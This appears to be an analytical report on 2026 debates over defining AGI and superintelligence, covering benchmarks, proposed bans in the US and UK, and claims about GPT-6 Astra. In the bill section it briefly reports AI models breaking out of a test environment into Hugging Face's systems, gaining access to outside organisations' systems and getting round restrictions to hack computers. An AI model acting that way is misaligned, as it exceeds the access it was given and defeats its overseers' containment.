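| Test | Work | Standard | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | self-contained tasks of about 7 hours | at least as good as a professional's work | 74% (February) |
| Agents' Last Exam | assignments from working professionals | task completed | about 25% (July) |
| Remote Labor Index | freelance projects of about 29 hours | at least as good as a professional's work | 15.8% (July) |
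| GDPx | long assignments in eleven fields | task completed | 12% (November) |
| AA-Briefcase | office projects lasting several weeks | every requirement met | 3% (June) |
| BankerToolBench | junior bankers' tasks of about 5 hours | ready to send to a client | 0% (April) |

By February 2026, an AI could already satisfy one reading of the charter, in which "most economically valuable work" means most self-contained desk tasks. On GDPval, which tests such tasks, judges preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a professional's in 60% of cases and called another 14% a tie. Brand and Burnham warn against concluding more than this, because GDPval's instructions include all the information a task needs, and nobody has to ask a question or revise a draft. They expect high scores on such tests to mean that workers will delegate more and spend longer checking the results, much as programmers now do.

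Scores fall sharply when the agent has to find the information itself. One GDPx assignment involves a private equity deal with about 2,000 files to search, and nearly every model scored zero in both finance and law. In AA-Briefcase, the stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. An employee who missed such details would seem competent until somebody needed one of them.

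The zero in the last row reflects a demanding standard, "ready to send", when junior bankers' drafts usually go to a supervisor first. The bankers judged that 13% of the outputs needed only light editing and 27% were useless, and 69% of the bankers said they would build on the AI's work. These results are strong evidence against high autonomy but quite good evidence that the AI is useful.

Newer models have improved on some of these figures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, using a measure that gives partial credit. On a separate test with real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts, which is impressive for a model but less reliable than an accountant needs to be. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are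 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability.

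## When does a system count as superintelligent?

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine would have to beat the best chess player at chess, the best novelist at writing novels and the best negotiator at striking deals, each by a wide margin.

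Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. But the argument doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed every engineer at designing AI could start the same process even if it was bad at other intellectual work, such as writing novels.

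In a 1998 paper, Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" people's mental performance in nearly every field that matters, without specifying which people. Bostrom also thought that a mind no cleverer than a person's could qualify if it were vastly faster, as could a huge group of ordinary minds that worked well together. Some kinds of superintelligence might therefore be ordinary AGI running on many more computer chips.

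Morris and colleagues' grid classes a system as an ASI if it outperforms all people, by any margin, on a wide range of non-physical tasks, though not necessarily every one. They add that an ASI might do things no person can, such as communicating with animals.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the most politically influential definition in the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and calls for a ban on developing them until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a US bill to stop the building of AI data centres, quotes this demand.

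| Definition | Compared with | Margin | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | the best person at each activity | "far" | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 2014 | people, unspecified | "greatly" | nearly every field that matters |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | the best person at each task | any | a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | "all humans" | "significantly" | essentially all cognitive tasks |

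Small changes to the Statement's wording can change which systems count as superintelligent. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, an opinion piece against the Statement, gives the Statement's definition as systems that "outperform humans in essentially all cognitive tasks". This leaves out "significantly" and the "all" before "humans", so it could cover a system slightly better than a typical adult, which many researchers would call an AGI.

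None of the four clearly compares a machine with humanity as a whole. "All humans" could mean everybody working together, but more naturally means each person separately. These standards differ greatly, since no one could design and build an airliner alone. In March 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year and smarter than all humans combined by 2029.

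### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

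Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years, so on this one problem the result surpassed what the best living mathematician, or the whole profession together, had achieved. The comparison is imperfect because Claude had learnt from those mathematicians' papers and had Levent Alpöge to guide it. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge on how he steered the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

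One could therefore say that a person working with a machine has beaten everyone else, but that the machine alone has not yet. This fairly describes who did the work, but it doesn't reduce Claude's part very much. Human teams had always had expert guidance and still failed, so guidance alone can't explain the proof.

The proof is a good reason to put Claude in the Superhuman row of the *narrow* column on the DeepMind grid, at least for proving theorems that someone else has already stated.

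The AI of late 2026 does not meet any of the four definitions of superintelligence. Claude Fable 5 failed nearly all the easy picture problems in *An Exam for Active Observers*, and no model that Epoch AI tried on its own work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A system with such gaps can't far surpass everyone at all intellectual activities, and it would be hard to argue that the gaps are small enough to satisfy "essentially all" or even Bostrom's slightly looser wording. Morris and colleagues' definition is the easiest to meet because it covers only a wide range of tasks and accepts any margin over humans. But it requires the system to beat the best person at each task, and the best agents still usually do worse than an ordinary professional on freelance projects. The limits of robots don't affect this conclusion because all four definitions concern mental work.

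### Superhuman at mathematics, but not an AGI

Mathematics suits AI systems partly because a computer can check a proof. During training, developers can give a model an enormous number of problems and automatically reward each correct solution. Checking is just as useful after training, because only one attempt has to succeed. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one proof in 500 tries is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the computer can identify the proof that works. A computer can't check a consultant's reports in the same way, so a consultant who wrote 500 reports, only five of them good, would be useless to a client, who would have to read them all.

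This helps explain how the same technology can settle a famous conjecture and still make mistakes that a junior office worker would be expected to avoid. A proof needs only the model's best attempt to succeed, while most jobs depend on its typical performance.

Many definitions of AGI also limit how much mathematics can count. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in *A Definition of AGI*, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. The paper's standard is the versatility of a well-educated adult, who doesn't need to prove the hypothesis but can almost always remember what happened last week.

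### Must superintelligence come after AGI?

People usually describe AI as progressing through stages. A July memo by the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026), for example, lists three stages, narrow AI, AGI and ASI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also describes superintelligence as AI that would surpass AGI.

Under some pairs of definitions, any superintelligent system is also an AGI. A system that beat everyone at every mental task would match a typical adult at those tasks, so Good's ultraintelligent machine would be an AGI under any definition that covers only mental tasks. But a loose definition of ASI can be easier to satisfy than a strict definition of AGI. A system that greatly exceeds people in 95 fields out of 100 but can't store long-term memories might well count as superintelligent for Bostrom, yet it could score no more than 90%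 under *A Definition of AGI*, which requires 100%. Similarly, a system that can't control a robot could meet the Statement's definition of superintelligence but fail the robotic-control criterion for AGI.

Even where AGI must come before superintelligence, the gap between them may be short. Some definitions require a system to match ordinary people at everything, so it counts as AGI only once its weakest ability reaches that level. By then, an AI with uneven abilities may be far better than people at most other things. Gubrud made a similar point earlier, remarking that reproducing human intelligence probably means surpassing it.

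The gap between AGI and superintelligence is much longer under a looser definition of AGI. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right that AGI had arrived by 2023, at least three years have passed without superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence to follow AGI "soon" may therefore agree about how fast the technology is moving and disagree only about the date from which to measure "soon".

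Good's argument also suggests a route to superintelligence that skips AGI. An AI that was superhuman only at AI research might design a superintelligence directly, even if it couldn't do other things people can, such as count the loops in a picture. Nobody has shown that such a narrow system could do this, and good research may itself require a wide range of abilities. The possibility has still influenced legislation meant to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it.

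### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had written safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned technology as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

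The summary of Sanders's proposed ban defines superintelligence in a way that is closer to AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day, and that OpenAI's president thought the model might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the ban as summarized would probably have made Astra illegal. But that day Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" and capable of operating beyond human control, which is a much higher standard.

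The sponsors' release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, narrows the definition to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The change seems to reflect the bill's text, which the Associated Press received in advance. The AP report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), uses "exceeds". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says the ban covers AI that "surpasses" human abilities in most fields.

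Whether a system counts as superintelligent depends a lot on the wording of the definition. Suppose an AI is better than people in 25 of 100 domains, equal to them in 30 and worse in 45.

- "Match or exceed across a broad range": 25 + 30 = 55 domains, so the ban probably applies.
- "Exceeds across most domains": 25 domains, so it doesn't.

The new wording doesn't specify how to count the domains and, unlike Good, Bostrom and the Statement, it requires no particular margin. An AI that was slightly better than people in 51 of 100 domains and hopeless in the rest would be a superintelligence. It also doesn't specify which people the AI must outperform. Most adults can't program, translate Portuguese or draft a contract, so the leading models of 2026 might already exceed a typical adult in most domains on a list that favoured desk work. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each domain,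 they clearly don't.

### Would the bill criminalise present AI?

The libertarian magazine Reason argues on different grounds that the bill would criminalize today's AI. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen focuses on the bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The definition of superintelligence therefore matters less, because a system can be illegal without being close to meeting it.

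The first listed trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen points out that the sponsors themselves say in their release that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also say that models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. By the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

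The argument is strong, but a court might decide that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, which is more than the sponsors claim in their release. A company whose staff risked prison would still be unwise to rely on that reading. Other traits look even broader. According to Roll Call, they include the ability to deceive humans. If the bill puts no limit on what counts as deception, GPT-4.5 had this ability when it passed the Turing test.

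The pause on advanced AI instead uses a measurement of computation. According to The Standard, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. Until the rules were ready, nobody would be allowed to train or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. For LLaMa-3.1-405B, that is 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵, so a model from 2024 is already over the threshold. An inspector can estimate this number without deciding what intelligence is, but it is a poor guide to what a system can do.

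The bill's sponsors might not regard its effect on present AI as a mistake. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office cited events from summer 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained access to outside organisations' systems. The office also said that leading AI companies had promised to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but had not taken meaningful steps to do so. Several employees of those companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

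A supporter could add that if superintelligence might be impossible to control, it makes sense to ban its precursors too. Governments restrict the materials for nuclear weapons for the same reason, and the sponsors compare their maximum sentence of 20 years to existing penalties for developing such weapons unlawfully. The comparison supports having a list of precursors more strongly than it supports this particular list, because inspectors can weigh uranium but have no agreed way to measure a capacity to deceive.

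Some people who share the sponsors' worries would prefer a less sweeping bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking the subject seriously, but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. The bill has not become law, and the Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Congress would then have to define recursive self-improvement instead of superintelligence. According to Reason, the existing bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once, without explaining it.

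### Definitions based on power

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a system also counts as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity, a test that makes no comparison with human ability. The wording of this test changed too. The first summary included systems able to disempower humanity by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, while the later release has only "overthrowing". This is a sensible correction, since a good propaganda program might undermine a government without being able to bring it down.

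This test is closer to what the sponsors fear. A machine that proved every open conjecture in mathematics but could do nothing else would threaten nobody, so it wouldn't meet the test. But the test is hard to apply, because examiners can give a system theorems to prove but can't let it try to overthrow a government. They would have to infer its power from smaller tests, such as hacking exercises, and people would disagree about how much those results showed. A system's power also depends on what people connect it to, so the same model might be harmless on a laptop but dangerous with access to a country's electricity grid.

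The British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by power alone. Under the bill, a superintelligence is an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026.

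The definition doesn't compare systems with people, list domains or require generality. A program that could only break into police and military networks might count as a superintelligence. Whether it did would depend partly on the defences, so a system could stop being superintelligent without changing if the police improved their computer security. The same system might also qualify in Britain but not in a country with better defences. This is tolerable in a security law, which is about the danger to one country, but very odd as an account of what superintelligence is.

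Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes an earlier American bill from 2025 that combined the two approaches. The bill would have set up a programme to assess systems that could work independently for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains and potentially modify themselves to escape control. The table compares the four texts.

| Text | Comparison with people | Power or independence | How the conditions combine |
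|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, first summary | matches or exceeds them across a broad range | could disempower humanity | either is enough |
| Sponsors' later release | exceeds them across most domains | could destroy or disempower humanity | either is enough |
| S. 2938, as Legisletter describes it | matches or exceeds them across most domains | works alone for long periods and might evade control | all together |
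| ControlAI, UK bill | none | could defeat or evade the British authorities | one condition |

The last column may matter most. "Match or exceed" is a low standard for superintelligence by itself, but this is less of a problem in S. 2938, where a system must also be highly independent to count. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, meeting one condition is enough to make a system illegal, so each condition has to be a good definition by itself.

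ControlAI's draft also lists precursors, including skill at cyberattacks, manipulating people and acquiring money, but it treats them differently from the way the American bill does. A system would not be illegal merely for having such a skill, but developers would have to take precautions against improving it. Anyone who deliberately set out to improve it substantially could be guilty of helping to develop a superintelligence. The draft also defines automated AI research more clearly. A system does such research if it chooses or materially influences the research's aims, designs or methods without a person approving them before each important stage. A company could at least keep records to show that someone had approved them. An individual who broke this rule could go to prison for life.

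The bill is unlikely to pass. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government was considering narrower measures on national security instead. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. ControlAI has also helped Sobel propose a separate amendment that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Since a system must be able to do all three by itself, the program that can only break into networks would probably no longer qualify. ControlAI has therefore promoted two definitions that could classify the same system differently.

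### Calling all AI "super intelligence"

While these lawmakers were trying to ban superintelligence, President Donald Trump applied the term to all AI. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that US documents would use "super" instead. Common Dreams quoted him as saying, "We will only encourage superintelligence," and commented that he was evidently unaware that the word already had a technical meaning.

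An executive order followed on 29 September. It told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The usual definition in federal law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. An email spam filter does that, so a federal agency may now have to call its spam filter super intelligence.

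The order doesn't change what the Sanders and Casar bill would ban, because a statute can define its own terms. It is more likely to confuse public debate. Casar answered Trump's speech by saying that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people" and that the president wanted to encourage it. Trump may only have meant that he wanted to encourage AI in general, including chatbots and spam filters, but a voter who heard both men could reasonably conclude that they disagreed about whether to build machines far more able than people.

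## Did GPT-6 Astra count as AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In a demonstration video, the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended his briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. AGI Society quotes him as saying in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

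The rest of the company was less keen on the term AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI's official launch posts did not use it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's campus there. Nvidia made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and it had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Both men had helped to supply what they were praising, which doesn't make them wrong but is a good reason to ask what they meant.

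### What Brockman and Huang meant by AGI

AGI Society complains that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web reports that Brockman did use a definition, OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, the phrase isn't a test. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the phrase refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and with what tools. Most short definitions of AGI leave the same questions unanswered.

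In the spring, Brockman had come closer to giving a test for AGI. R&D World reports that he considered himself "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He said its abilities would still be uneven, but that even at its weakest it could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

OpenAI's results suggest that Astra had not reached that level. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. Such tests use deliberately hard tasks, so Astra's success rate on everyday ones is probably higher. But Brockman's standard concerned the system's weakest performance, and it is hard to say that a system can do almost any computer task when it failed more than a quarter of those on OSWorld 2.0.

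Huang's standard has changed more. In 2023 he described AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and he expected it within five years, according to HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”*. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. This time he meant an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at "0%". Kahn (2026) noted in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’* that recent research papers had reached the opposite conclusion.

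If Huang was right in March, AGI existed six months before Astra, so it can't have arrived with Astra. If he was using a stricter standard in September, he did not explain it. The March standard is also poor, because an app's popularity depends a great deal on luck and fashion. Most people will never create a billion-dollar company, and nobody doubts their general intelligence for that reason.

Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its benchmark scores also has to decide whether its competitors qualify. TechSpot (2026) observed that Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude in some areas. If the criterion is overall strength, there was a similar case for Claude, though neither Brockman nor Huang seems to have called Claude an AGI.

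### What the critics required instead

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities". He offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He is probably right that such things exist. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, failed most of the easy picture problems in *An Exam for Active Observers*, and one new model is unlikely to have fixed every weakness of that kind. But failing a few trivial tasks disqualifies Astra only if an AGI must match people at everything, and Morris and colleagues did not expect to require that.

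Ben Goertzel, who helped to spread the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first objection is weak, since a system that could do everything Goertzel does, but faster, would be an AGI by almost any definition, so his real requirement is creativity. Joscha Bach repeated his complaint about data and added that a truly intelligent system would not need vast computing power for the simplest query. That is an objection to Astra's design more than to its abilities. Agüera y Arcas, whose criterion is generality, had no reason to treat Astra as a turning point, because he thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models.

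Gary Marcus, who is known as an AI skeptic, wrote on the day of the release that GPT-6 Astra was by several accounts a genuine advance (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus, 2026). He was pleased that it built explicit models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, recording in symbols how each control worked, because he had argued for years that AI needed something similar. He still denied that success at the games was proof of AGI, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. His criterion for AGI is flexibility outside tests. Earlier in the year, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores with "real world flexibility".

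Rebecca Johnson does not believe that Astra is an AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Unlike the previous objection, hers doesn't depend on any failure by Astra. She says a high score on a benchmark shows only strong performance on that benchmark. Strictly, her argument supports withholding judgment, since a term that unstable can't be used to decide whether Astra is an AGI.

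One outside organisation, the consultancy Forrester, agreed with Huang. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applied criteria that Forrester had published in August 2025. Forrester defines AGI as software that acts autonomously towards goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It judged Astra good at building tools because the model had written its own program libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3. Astra only just passed on learning, because it lost what it had learnt when each run ended, and collaboration was its weakest area.

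Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria in advance, which neither Brockman nor Huang did, but the criteria don't fit together well. The general definition requires a system to act autonomously and across domains, while the first of Forrester's four stages, "competent AGI", requires only that it act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Forrester found that Astra had reached the first stage. A system that had reached only that stage would not meet the general definition, and many people would call it a good narrow assistant.

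### The AGI Society's review

On 10 September the AGI Society, which grew out of Goertzel's circle of researchers, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Besides the Turing test and the coffee test, its list includes:

- the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design
- Nilsson's Employment Test, about whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do
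- the Robot Student Test, in which a robot takes a university course like any other student
- the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which uses automatically generated environments and can stop at any point
- learning to play Atari video games, controlling robots in varied surroundings, making scientific discoveries without help and driving a car.

The results for Astra mainly covered reasoning, learning and work on a computer. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard academic questions. It also reported 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, presumably with partial credit. ARC Prize independently tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the review could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence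 had not been directly evaluated on Astra, according to the review.

GPT-4.5's success on the Turing test depended so heavily on its prompt that we can't infer from it that Astra would pass, although Astra probably would with suitable instructions. This is an exception, since earlier models' results are normally a reasonable guide to how a stronger successor would do.

Another difficulty in interpreting the Lovelace Test is that engineers can rarely explain in detail why a language model wrote one sentence rather than another, so almost any original output might seem to pass. But if a general account of the model's training counts as an explanation, perhaps no output could. The test was meant to detect the sort of creativity that Goertzel finds missing, but it doesn't settle his disagreement with Brockman.

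The review also warns against giving Astra credit for other systems' work. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The solution is strong evidence of what OpenAI's technology can do, but it is evidence only that Astra can formalise and verify proofs.

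### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The most concrete standard in the argument came from a bet. On 30 December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out ten tasks agreed on by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses. Both agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

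They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. In the order in which they list them, the tasks are:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain its characters; do much the same with a new novel; write obituaries of New York Times quality without false claims; learn almost any new video game within hours |
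| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a Nobel-level scientific discovery; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet would not depend on progress in hardware. A single system does not have to do every task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

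A pass mark of eight is very high. A system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would score six, so it would still need two of the four tasks at the limit of human ability. An ordinary adult would score four at most, and probably fewer, since not many people could write an obituary for the New York Times. A system that reached eight would have a strong claim to be an AGI, but one that failed might still be as able as a typical person.

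Forrester similarly complains that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. But Forrester is wrong to accuse Marcus of moving the threshold by helping to write *A Definition of AGI* and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks. That paper appeared in October 2025, ten months after the bet. Marcus has two standards of very different difficulty, and it's fair to ask which one he means, but he didn't invent the harder one in response to Astra.

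On 3 September, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Three days later he estimated that Astra might succeed at one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The strongest candidates are probably the video games and the mathematical proofs. Astra learnt nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but these have no words, don't need quick reactions and are much simpler than most games on sale. It also formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in a computer-checked form. The bet's suggested test is stricter because it requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, though it includes only papers that rely on results already in the libraries of formal mathematics.

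The Riemann hypothesis is also the best candidate for a Nobel-level discovery. But Levent Alpöge guided the work, so it is doubtful whether it meets the condition of little or no human involvement. As of December 2026, a reasonable count for AI as a whole is therefore about two, with a third debatable.

The true number could be higher, because the bet concerns what AI can do, even if no one has made it do so yet. The judges may count a task as feasible if it would take roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. For example, a model might already be able to follow a new film, though no one has proved it. The judges may take months to decide, so there may be no official count until 2028.

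### The criteria applied to Astra

The table applies the report's six criteria to GPT-6 Astra. "Untested" means there was no published result for Astra itself when the AGI Society did its review.

| Criterion | Evidence for Astra | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam; Turing test untested | probably met | fairly high for answering questions, lower for passing as a person |
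| Scored reasoning | no total under *A Definition of AGI*; Burnell and colleagues' profile untested | untested, but probably not met | moderate |
| Learning | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | met for simple games; other skills untested | high for the games, low beyond them |
| Body | two household demonstrations with a robot's ready-made skills | success rate untested; probably not met | fairly high |
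| Emotions | none; earlier models beat people on written tests | untested | low either way |
| Paid work | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | not met | high |

Astra does best on talk because that criterion requires only good answers, however they are produced. Chen and colleagues thought the best models of early 2026 already gave as much evidence of general intelligence as an individual person does, and Astra is stronger than those models. A reader who accepts their argument should count Astra as an AGI and date the arrival of AGI several months earlier than Huang did in September.

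On scored reasoning, Astra probably falls short of AGI because of one weakness, its long-term memory. *A Definition of AGI* requires full marks on every ability, including storing long-term memories, and Forrester reports that Astra lost what it learnt in a game when the run ended. Saved notes might earn it some credit, especially from Burnell and colleagues, but full marks seem unlikely because Astra did much worse at ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its own notes to rely on.

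People could reasonably disagree about how to judge Astra on robotic control, because it chose the steps in the robot's tasks while other programs moved the robot's arms. If choosing the steps is enough, Astra may be closer to meeting the criterion than the table suggests, though no robot has come close to doing the range of housework a ten-year-old can.

Astra's computer-use scores are too low to meet the charter's "highly autonomous" standard for paid work, even if physical jobs are excluded. A large share of real office work also involves scattered information and vague requests, which current agents handle badly.

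### An earlier test of the same argument

In June 2026, three months before Astra's release, Aguilera Briones similarly tested the claim that current AI systems in general are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones grouped prominent definitions by what they count as an achievement, then checked whether the claim would hold under each group, using evidence from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

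| Family of definitions | Did it certify the claim? | Nearest result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | yes | talk: probably met |
| Place in a classification of capabilities | no | no direct equivalent |
| Scores on psychological abilities | no | scored reasoning: probably not met |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | no | learning: met for simple games |
| Economic value | undecided without evidence that AI replaces labour | paid work: not met |
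| Refusal to give a yes-or-no verdict | no verdict | Rebecca Johnson's position |

The two sets of verdicts mostly agree, and the clearest difference reflects a change in the facts. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24% of its private problems, so the verdict for the learning family was easy to reach. A year later, Astra was using fewer moves than people on nearly every level of a harder test. On paid work, the 2026 results make "not met" easier to defend than "undecided". Aguilera Briones might still object that a benchmark does not show what employers do. That is true, but an agent that cannot do most of the work when tested can hardly have replaced the people who do it.

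The exercise also has no separate families for emotions or for controlling a body, so someone who thinks an AGI must be able to cook or console a friend would find no assessment of either ability.

The claim satisfied only the performance family of definitions because it is about systems outperforming people on many tasks, and those definitions count only performance on tasks. The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the claim sound stricter than it is. *A Definition of AGI* uses the same phrase with a demanding list of ten abilities, which the claim replaces with "many cognitive tasks".

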